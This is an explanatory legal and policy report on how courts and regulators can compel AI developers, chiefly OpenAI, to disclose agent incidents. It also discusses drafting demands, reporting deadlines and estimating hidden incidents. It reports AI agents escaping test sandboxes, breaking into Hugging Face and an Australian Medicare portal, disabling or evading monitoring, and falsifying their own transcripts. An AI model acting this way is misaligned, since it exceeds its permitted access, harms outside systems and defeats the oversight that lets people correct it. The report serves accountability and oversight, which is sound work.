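The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. They want to see ChatGPT conversations partly to learn how often the chatbot reproduces their articles. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million conversations, but later proposed to hand over only those that its own search found to involve the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with users' identifying details removed.

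OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant and that producing them would invade its users' privacy. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had taken privacy into account, since the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the rest. OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Conversations without copied text could matter too, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT.

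The order lets the publishers check what a keyword search would have missed. With such a search, they would have seen only the conversations that matched OpenAI's terms. A passage that ChatGPT had lightly reworded might not match any term, and the publishers could not have told how many such passages there were. With the full sample, they can try their own terms, read some conversations that match none of them, and estimate how often conversations contain copied text. If one conversation in 100,000 did, the sample would hold about 200 examples.

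An authority looking for incidents could copy part of this approach by asking for a random sample of the test runs that the developer's search had not selected. If the developer says that its search found every escape, and an official finds three escapes in a sample of 10,000 rejected runs, the search has failed. If she finds none, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 of the rejected runs contain one. Among a million rejected runs, up to about 300 could still contain escapes. The check is therefore good at exposing a careless search, but finding no escapes in the sample does not prove that the search found them all.

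#### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, arguing that deposition testimony had contradicted OpenAI's claims that data could not be searched. OpenAI filed its opposition on 14 August. The accusation comes from opponents with a lot of money at stake, and a judge would have to compare OpenAI's exact claims with the witness's exact testimony.

The two might be compatible. "We cannot search this data" may mean that no search is technically possible, that the legal department's tool cannot do it, or that it would take engineers three months. Vercel apparently made an honest mistake of the second kind. But a holder that means three months should say so, because a judge may decide that three months of work is reasonable.

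Whatever the judge decides about OpenAI, a deposition is a sensible way to test a claim that data is unsearchable. A written statement gives the requester no details to check. In a deposition, a lawyer can ask the witness who tried to search the data, with which tool, and whether anyone at the company searches it for another purpose, such as finding bugs. In *Bronston*, Burger expected the questioner to ask follow-up questions like these. The publishers did not file their motion until about two and a half years after the Times had sued.

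### Questions from Brussels and Washington

The European Commission sent its first requests to model providers under the AI Act in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but accounts differ. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions after learning about some incidents from the press.

This does not show that either company gave a poor answer in August. The Commission may not have asked about such incidents, or the company may have discovered them only after it replied. It is also debatable whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. A further question is not a finding of breach, and before officials could fine either company, they would need to compare its August reply with what it knew at the time.

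Still, the AI Office, which can fine companies directly, learned of some incidents from the press. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Office without waiting for a request, so a provider that knew of a qualifying incident should have reported it. For incidents that did not qualify, the press supplied information that the law does not require companies to report.

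The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide investigation, which Myrow said could take years. In October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands and sought testimony from executives. Testimony lets its lawyers ask follow-up questions, as the publishers' lawyers could, but executives may know less about incidents than their engineers. The FTC could ask the executives who keeps the incident records and then question those people.

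The FTC can also compare answers from several developers, which an authority investigating one company cannot do. Suppose it asks five developers with similar models how often an agent left its test environment, and the answers are 80, 65, 70, 40 and 1. The answer of 1 does not prove that anything is missing, but it gives the FTC a good reason to question that developer first. Pusateri's complaint that every major lab has this problem makes a very low number from another lab harder to believe. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

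Such comparisons can be unfair to the companies that monitor their models most closely, because they will find more incidents. A developer with almost no monitoring could report a single incident in good faith. The FTC should therefore ask how each company looks for incidents as well as how many it found. Fifteen other states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on the Hugging Face attack, so several authorities may receive separate answers about the same events. Any difference between those answers would be worth investigating, if confidentiality rules let the authorities share them.

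### How the gaps came to light

The table includes incidents that OpenAI itself had not known about, because a gap in the developer's knowledge becomes a gap in its answer.

| What was missing | Who or what revealed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's knowledge that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | The victim | Days after the attack |
| OpenAI's knowledge that its agents had accessed an Australian government site | OpenAI's own review | About three months after the event |
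| Details of most of the 80 or more incidents in California's complaint | OpenAI's own count, which exceeded what it had disclosed | Before 16 November, in the course of the state's investigation |
| The truth about whether data was searchable, if the publishers are right | A witness at a deposition | About two and a half years into the lawsuit |
| The European Commission's knowledge of some incidents | Journalists | Before its further questions in November |

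Only California could tell from the answer itself that something was missing, and the other requesters needed another source. The victim and the journalists could help only because an agent had reached something outside the company or because someone had talked. None of these disputes began because an authority noticed that the developer had left out a purely internal incident.

The table is also biased, since it can list only gaps that somebody found. Five discoveries could mean that gaps are usually found eventually, or that there were five hundred and the rest are still hidden, and we can't tell which from the disputes alone.

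Employees could reveal internal incidents, and California is asking anyone with information to contact its Department of Justice. But the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If that is true, some people who know something will not come forward.

### Estimating what is still missing

An authority with two separate lists of incidents can do better than guess. Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and making a second catch. If half the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. For incidents, let *A* be the number on the developer's list, *B* the number on a list that outsiders compiled, and *C* the number on both. The estimated total is

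*N* ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*.

Suppose a developer lists 80 incidents that reached other people's systems. Victims and security companies have found 20 such incidents, and 16 of those are on the developer's list. The estimated total is 80 × 20 / 16 = 100. The two lists together contain 84 different incidents, so about 16 would be on neither. With such small numbers the estimate is rough, and any total from about 85 to 140 would be plausible.

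The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the other list. It fails completely for purely internal incidents, because outsiders have almost no chance of finding them. It also fails if the developer reads the outsiders' list before writing its own. The developer will include incidents that newspapers have already reported, so the overlap will look perfect even if the developer's own search was poor. The overlap is also inflated when a victim knows about an intrusion only because the developer sent a notice.

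An authority that wants to test an answer should therefore withhold some of what it knows. Alabama's lawyers quoted OpenAI's blog post and a Reuters story in their subpoena, which made their requests clear but revealed to OpenAI which events they already knew about. If Hugging Face or another company had privately reported a different intrusion, the lawyers could have left it out and waited to see whether OpenAI mentioned it. Something similar happened by accident when a customer wrote to the European Commission about General Electric's turbine.

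This could look like a trap, and a company might have left out the withheld incident for an innocent reason, such as reading a word more narrowly. The authority should ask for an explanation before it accuses anyone. Even so, it could point to a specific omission, which American judges expect requesters to do and most requesters are unable to do.

### What this implies for the four views

California's dispute fits the view that the requester should prove the gap, perhaps better than supporters of that view might have expected. The developer's own count is about as specific as evidence of missing details could be. The publishers also found testimony to support their suspicion, if their account of the deposition is right. But both California and the publishers depended on information from OpenAI. If OpenAI had answered California without giving a total, the state would have had blog posts and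 redacted messages, and much less to show a judge.

OpenAI was candid about the figure of 80, which appears in the complaint, Bonta's statement and much of the news coverage, usually as evidence against the company. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer never to give a total. An authority can remove that choice by demanding a sworn count, with the date and a one-line description of each incident.

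OpenAI had already counted the incidents, which supports the view that the holder must prove its answer complete. It could not easily argue that listing them would be too burdensome, though it might have good security reasons to leave out some technical details. The late discovery of the Australian incident is a reason not to require a guarantee that no other incident existed. OpenAI would have failed to meet it because it did not know about that incident. It could fairly have been required to describe how it searched for incidents, which systems it monitored, and when its monitoring had failed.

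Fines look more useful here than in the calculation for a single hidden fact, because a developer that hides many incidents is more likely to get caught. If each omitted incident has a chance *p* of coming to light, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* incidents does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each omitted incident had a 2% chance of surfacing, the invented developer that left out eleven would face a 20% chance that at least one would surface. If it left out 53, the chance would be about 66%. In the earlier example of a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine under the AI Act outweighed the gain from withholding once the chance of detection passed about 6%. Hiding many incidents would therefore be a bad risk for a developer, but it might still profit from hiding one.

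The independence assumption overstates the authority's chance of discovering hidden incidents, because a developer that wanted to cheat would disclose the incidents that had victims and hide the ones that stayed on its own network, where the chance of discovery may be close to zero. Fines also do nothing about incidents the developer has not noticed. They are better suited to a refusal like the one California alleges, where both sides know details exist and a daily fine could push the company to hand them over. California's subpoena carries no such fine unless a court first orders OpenAI to comply.

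The strongest argument for letting outsiders examine the records is that no other method reliably uncovers internal incidents. But even outsiders with full access would start from the developer's logs, which may be incomplete because AI agents have interfered with both transcripts and monitoring.

An inspector could get around part of this problem by testing the monitoring directly. Software engineers sometimes plant known bugs in a program to see how many their testers catch. An inspector could stage 20 harmless escapes in a developer's test environment without telling the people who watch it, then check how many appear in the tracker. If only 12 do, the tracker probably misses a good share of real escapes too. It could miss an even larger share of those, because staged escapes may be easier to spot than those of an agent that is trying to hide. The test would need the developer's permission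 or a court order, but unlike a list from victims or journalists, it would work for incidents that never leave the company's network.

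## Does the wording of the demand decide what comes back?

Staged escapes can show that a developer's monitoring misses events, but a developer with good monitoring may still read the authority's question as excluding events it detected. In the invented example, the company left out nine of the eleven missing incidents because of how it read "incident" and "authorised". If most narrow answers come from unclear wording, careful drafting could achieve more than larger fines, but if most come from evasion, a company that loses one convenient reading will look for another.

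How much the wording matters depends on whether the requester wants a name, a set of records or an account of what went wrong.

### Names

The usual English order for identifying a wrongdoer is named after *Norwich Pharmacal*, a 1973 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest British court. Norwich Pharmacal held a patent on a chemical for animal feed and knew that others were importing it without a licence, but didn't know who they were. The customs authorities knew the importers' names and refused to disclose them. The court ordered them to do so, because anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, has a duty to help the victim identify the wrongdoer. The applicant must have an arguable case that somebody wronged it and must need the name in order to act. It normally pays the third party's costs.

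In the United States, the victim usually sues a "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to subpoena whoever can name him, often an internet provider. If the suit is over something Doe wrote, courts protect his anonymity more carefully. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to notify the anonymous writer, quote the statements it objected to and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice requirement and required enough evidence to get the claim to a jury, but dropped the separate weighing. Both courts refused to unmask the writer.

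These tests would protect a person who used a chatbot to write an anonymous attack on a politician, but they would do little for someone whose AI agent broke into a server, because a break-in is not speech.

The difficulty with agents is more often that several names are available and none is obviously the right one. Suppose a company finds an agent in its systems, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose model it was. The company's logs contain an internet address, which leads to a hosting company that knows who rented the machine. That customer may be an AI developer or a business that resells access to a model. A developer can usually link a request to an account, a model version and a particular run, and the account to an email address and a payment card, but it may not know who was typing. If a business resold the access, the developer may know only the business. If somebody downloaded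 a model and ran it on their own machine, the developer may have no record at all.

An order to name "the user responsible" can get a true but useless answer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and had been researching medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI could therefore have replied that there was no user. A better order would ask which account or internal team started the run, which model and instructions it used, and who else would know if the recipient does not.

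Precise details from the requester also help. In a federal search warrant made public in October 2025, investigators asked OpenAI for information on the person behind two specific ChatGPT prompts. A suspect had told an undercover agent what he had typed, so investigators could give OpenAI the text of the prompts. Without that text, OpenAI would have had little to distinguish one user from hundreds of millions.

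### Records

In March 2019, while investigating how Facebook used data and ran its Marketplace service, the European Commission ordered the company, now called Meta, to hand over internal documents by category. This left Meta to decide which documents belonged in each category. Meta sent "only a handful of documents" when officials had expected many more, according to lecture slides on *T-451/20* by Alessi (2026).

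The Commission then chose the search terms itself. In November 2019 it ordered Meta to produce 58 custodians' documents containing those terms. After six months of argument over the terms, it issued new orders covering only three executives, with a possible penalty of €8 million a day. By August 2020 Meta had submitted almost a million documents.

Few public cases come this close to a before-and-after test of wording, since the company and the investigations stayed the same. The comparison is still rough, because a million documents may contain no more useful evidence than a well-chosen thousand, and the threat of a daily penalty may also have affected the response. *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports Meta's objection that the search terms included common phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down". In its appeal, published on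 EUR-Lex, Meta argued that the terms were bound to produce an "overwhelming predominance of irrelevant documents" and had done so.

Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the orders and lost in May 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), the Commission may demand information if it could "reasonably suppose", when it asks, that the information may help it determine whether a company broke the competition rules. Meta had challenged some of the terms as examples of a general problem, but the court refused to judge the request as a whole. It reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application, so the others stood.

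A long list of search terms is hard to overturn because a company that proves one term too vague is excused only from producing the documents which that term alone would find, and must still produce the rest. Meta told the Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, that investigators were "draining an ocean to catch a fish", according to Crofts (2025), in *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn 'aberrant' info demands*. Advocate General Rantos, whose advice does not bind the judges, disagreed and argued that numbers alone cannot determine whether a request is necessary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026).

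#### Definitions, dates and systems

The Commission went further when it investigated whether the media company Vivendi had taken control of its rival Lagardère too early. Mondaq's *Procedural Themes In EU Merger Enforcement* describes a request to Vivendi that covered fifteen named people, about a hundred search terms and nearly four years. "Documents" included drafts, metadata, messages on WhatsApp and Signal, and deleted files the company could still recover from backups. Personal phones counted if their owners had used them for work even once. If one message matched a search term, the company had to produce the whole conversation, according to Mondaq's *Vivendi/Lagardère*. The General Court upheld all of this in June 2026.

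Much of this would carry over to an AI developer. The phrase about recoverable deleted files would have covered the deletion queue that Vercel's staff could not see, but would not have given them a tool to search it. Asking for whole conversations matters because an engineer might write "it did it again" without using any word on the list.

Search terms suit AI incidents less well. The invented developer searched for "escape" and missed an event that a research team had called a "containment failure". An authority that picked the terms itself could easily make the same mistake, because it doesn't know the company's vocabulary. It would do better to ask first for the names of the systems that hold incident records, the teams that use them and the labels they apply to unusual behaviour. The answer might fit on two pages, and the authority could then write its main demand in the developer's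 own words. It should also resist the kind of trade the Commission made with Meta, which cut the number of people covered from 58 to three executives. Executives may well have discussed how Facebook used its data, but the person who writes up an agent's misbehaviour is probably an engineer several levels down.

Dates need similar care. A demand for events "since 1 January" leaves unclear when the period ends and whether it covers a December event that the developer discovered in March.

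An authority needs to have records preserved before it settles the wording of its demand. OpenAI had already erased the agents' earlier messages when the state attorneys general wrote to it, and no wording could have recovered them. An authority can send a short preservation notice on the first day and argue about scope afterwards. The notice should list agent transcripts, messages between agents, network logs and monitoring alerts, and tell the company to switch off automatic deletion.

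The format of the records determines what the requester can do with them. An official who receives a twelve-row tracker as a spreadsheet can sort it by date, count the redactions and compare each row with the network logs. She can do none of this if it arrives as a scanned image with one black rectangle across eleven of the rows. US federal rules allow a requester to specify the form of electronic records, subject to objection. A requester can ask for the tracker in its original format, with its edit history and a separate mark for every redacted field.

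### Incidents

A demand for incidents depends on definitions more than the other two demands do, because the records may not use the word "incident." Legislators have faced the same problem when deciding what developers must report without being asked.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds fixed deadlines. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have their own lists. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

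| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of a model | From 2 days (critical infrastructure) to 15 days (for example, harm to health or property) after the developer learns of its model's involvement, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
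| SB 53 | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same events as SB 53 | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident |

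Most of these definitions are based on harm, which is sensible for a duty that applies every day, since officials would otherwise receive too many reports of minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong web page. But an authority that copied such a definition into a demand would miss most of what it probably wants to know. California says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, yet SB 53 would have required reports of few if any of those events unless somebody was hurt or the agents' deception pointed to a risk of catastrophe. Of the invented developer's twelve entries, the five in which a model got into somebody else's system might count as cybersecurity breaches under the EU code. The entry in which a model switched off a monitoring tool might count under SB 53, and the other six would probably count under none of the definitions.

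#### Models still in testing

Many of these events happened in tests, which raises a further doubt under European law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Article 2(8) gives them a good starting point, because it excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market.

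A Commission official quoted by the site said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The same paragraph of the Act gives this position some support, because it says that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". Developers can answer that the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for an agent to break into another company. But it would be odd if a developer that tested its model openly on the internet had to follow the Act while one whose model got there by accident did not. The Act's purpose seems to favour the Commission, but its wording does so less clearly, and no court has yet decided the question.

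The dispute has not stopped all reporting. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers over model providers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents before those incidents became public (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). But companies have more reason to tell a regulator about an incident that is about to become public than about one that never will.

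The practical danger with a demand under the Act is that a developer silently leaves out every event it considers part of a test. Officials could ask the developer to list those events separately or to state that it is withholding them for this reason. A developer that believes the Act does not apply could still refuse, but officials would know and could take the dispute to court.

#### The Medicare portal

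The Australian case shows both the effect and the limits of a fixed deadline. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, according to documents that a minister tabled in parliament and Information Age summarised. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. About seven weeks later, the company discovered its agents' access to a New South Wales government website, which was a separate event.

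OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare web portal, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion two weeks later and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

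The agency learned of the intrusion 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the agency would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. Under the EU code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, it would have known by 17 August, and under California's 15-day limit, by 27 August. Earlier notice would have mattered because the portal stayed online with the same weakness until 15 September, and a human attacker could have used it in the meantime.

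None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days, because a developer has no reason to look for incidents if the deadline runs from discovery. If it ran from the event itself, developers would be penalized for not reporting what they did not know. A compromise would be to start it when a reasonable review of the developer's own alerts would have revealed the event, though lawyers could dispute that date for months.

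The deadline would also have mattered only if the event was reportable. The agent read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. Nobody was hurt, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government called the impact low. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the event under the harm-based lists in California and New York, even if the portal had been in Sacramento or Albany. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might have covered it, depending on how strictly "serious" is read.

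The notice also has to reach someone. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, describing first a "security vulnerability" and then what its model had done. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They spent several days confirming the weakness, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear until 19 September. A reporting law should name the office that receives reports and require developers to state in the first line that a model entered a system without permission.

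On 18 September a ministerial adviser, citing news reports, wrote that OpenAI had publicly committed to disclosing incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve. The adviser did not know whether the Medicare intrusion fell into either group. Under such targets, the company decides when an incident is ready.

### The invented demand, rewritten

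The authority in the invented example asked for "all incidents since 1 January in which a model acted outside its authorised environment". A functional definition describes what the model did and avoids labels that the company can define for itself. Such a definition could draw on the Florida attorney general's complaint against OpenAI, which, as quoted by The National Law Review, lists "bypassing guardrails, creating message boards, escaping sandboxes, website hijacking" and attempts to bypass monitors. A revised demand could read as follows.

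1. **Events.** Report every event in which a model or agent that the company operated, whether in training, testing, internal use or public service, reached a system, network or account that its written instructions did not assign to it; used a password or key that nobody had given it for the task; disabled, altered or evaded monitoring or records; or set up a means of communication that the company had not provided. Include an event even if the connection was open, the system belonged to the company, or the company has another name for such events.
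2. **Period.** Cover 1 January to the date of the answer, and any earlier event that the company discovered in that time.
3. **Count.** Give a total for each category. Then give each event its own row, with its date, the date of discovery, the model, the run, the systems reached and any outsiders affected. Treat separate test runs as separate events.
4. **Search.** List the systems, people, dates and terms searched, the relevant systems not searched, and any records lost. Identify everything withheld and the reason. Explain how the company read any wording that it found unclear.
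5. **Oath.** The engineer responsible for incident records and the lawyer who approved the company's reading of this demand must swear to the answer and be available for questions.
6. **Updates.** Report any further event or correction within five days of discovering it, until the authority closes the inquiry.

The first clause covers nine of the eleven missing events. The seven "anomalies" count because it no longer matters whether a model got into somebody else's system, and the two events involving a connection left open by mistake count because the clause explicitly includes them. The second clause covers the event in August. The "containment failure" also counts, whatever the research team called it, so an honest developer would answer "twelve". Under the fourth clause, a company that had searched three people's files for one word would have to disclose that it had done so.

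| Clause | What it blocks | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Private definitions of "incident" and "authorised" | Disputes over what vague instructions had assigned to the model |
| Period | An early cut-off date | Events that nobody has discovered yet |
| Count | A blog post in place of an answer; redactions merged into one block | Descriptions too thin to be useful |
| Search | Undisclosed limits on files and search words; a bare claim that data is unsearchable | A false account of the search; events that no system recorded |
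| Oath | A signer who knows very little | A signer who lies, or whose colleagues mislead her |
| Updates | Silence about later discoveries | Slowness in deciding that something is an event |

The developer could still claim privilege over its investigators' letters to the general counsel, but not over the facts required in the rows. Events would also be hard to count. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a company could reasonably count that as one event or several hundred. The rule about separate test runs resolves some of these ambiguities but probably creates a few new ones.

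Not every authority could use all six clauses. To demand the count, for example, an authority would need a power like the FTC's to require written reports. Ofcom can go further, since the UK's Online Safety Act lets it send a notice to anyone it believes could "generate or obtain" the information, according to The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). In a California lawsuit, the requester would have to replace the update clause with repeated questions.

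The rewritten demand also helps an authority tell poor drafting from evasion. If the developer answered "one" to the original and "twelve" to the revision, the wording was at least partly to blame, and the authority now has the count it wanted. If the developer answers "one" again, someone has sworn to a false count or to a search that did not happen. The authority may still not find out, but if it does, it can prove fault far more easily than with the first answer.

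The real disputes suggest that wording is only one of several causes of inadequate answers. Meta produced a handful of documents when the demand let it choose which ones to hand over, and far more when the demand was better worded. Vercel received a warrant for a named account, which left little room for interpretation, but failed to comply because its staff used the wrong tools. California says that OpenAI refused to give details of incidents it had already counted, and if that is true, rewording the demand would not have helped.

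### The case against so much detail

A long demand gives its recipient more to challenge, but most recent challenges in Europe have failed. Meta, TikTok and X tried to overturn information notices from Ofcom and lost, in addition to the Meta and Vivendi challenges discussed above. Much like the third clause above, the notices asked for counts by category, including how many posts the companies had removed and how many users had seen those posts before removal. X called its notice the most burdensome that any regulator had sent it and put the cost at millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*.

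The High Court ruled for Ofcom on 30 October 2026. The companies had shown that compliance was expensive, but not how much the notices added to what they already had to spend under the Act. According to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, the judges found that the companies had not sufficiently explained why the notices would be onerous. The court did not decide how far repeated requests might together become excessive, which could matter for a demand that includes a duty to update.

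By the same reasoning, an AI developer that already reviews its agents' records for its own purposes would have to separate the cost of that review from the cost of reporting the results. For OpenAI, giving an authority a list of its findings would add only a small fraction to what it already spends. The argument is weaker for a smaller developer that has never searched its transcripts and would have to start because of the demand.

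Delay is a better objection than overbreadth. Ofcom sent its notices in February and was still waiting for the judgment eight months later. Meta delivered the million documents seventeen months after the Commission's first request, with about six of those months spent negotiating search terms. Litigation does not always delay disclosure, since Meta and Vivendi both produced documents while their cases were pending. Vivendi had argued that it could not obtain some of them from its parent group, then obtained them. But new versions of frontier models appear every few months, and a developer could retire the model in question before an authority finished defining "event". An authority that needs to act quickly could first demand the count and send the preservation notice, with a two-week deadline, and request the detailed rows later.

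A detailed demand can also produce more records than anyone can read. Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of instances of misbehaviour. If the response had a row for each, the break-ins would be hard to find among cases where an agent ignored a minor instruction. The authority could ask for totals in every category but full rows only for incidents where a model reached an outside system or interfered with monitoring. It could then choose a random sample of the rest to see in full.

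Conduct that nobody foresaw is the hardest to cover in a demand. An authority that wrote its list in early 2026 might have included stolen passwords and disabled monitors, but probably not a thousand agents setting up a message board or agents falsifying their own transcripts. If the list is precise, a developer can argue that anything missing from it is outside the demand, and courts that protect literal answers, as in *Bronston*, would have some sympathy with that argument.

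A catch-all category helps, but it makes the demand vague again. If the demand adds "any other unauthorised conduct", the developer again decides what was unauthorised, and *Taggart* would protect it from contempt if there was a fair ground of doubt. A narrower version would cover any behaviour that the company's own staff recorded as unexpected, unsafe or contrary to instructions. The authority could check the answer against the tracker. The developer could hardly claim not to understand its own labels, though it might tell its engineers to use milder ones.
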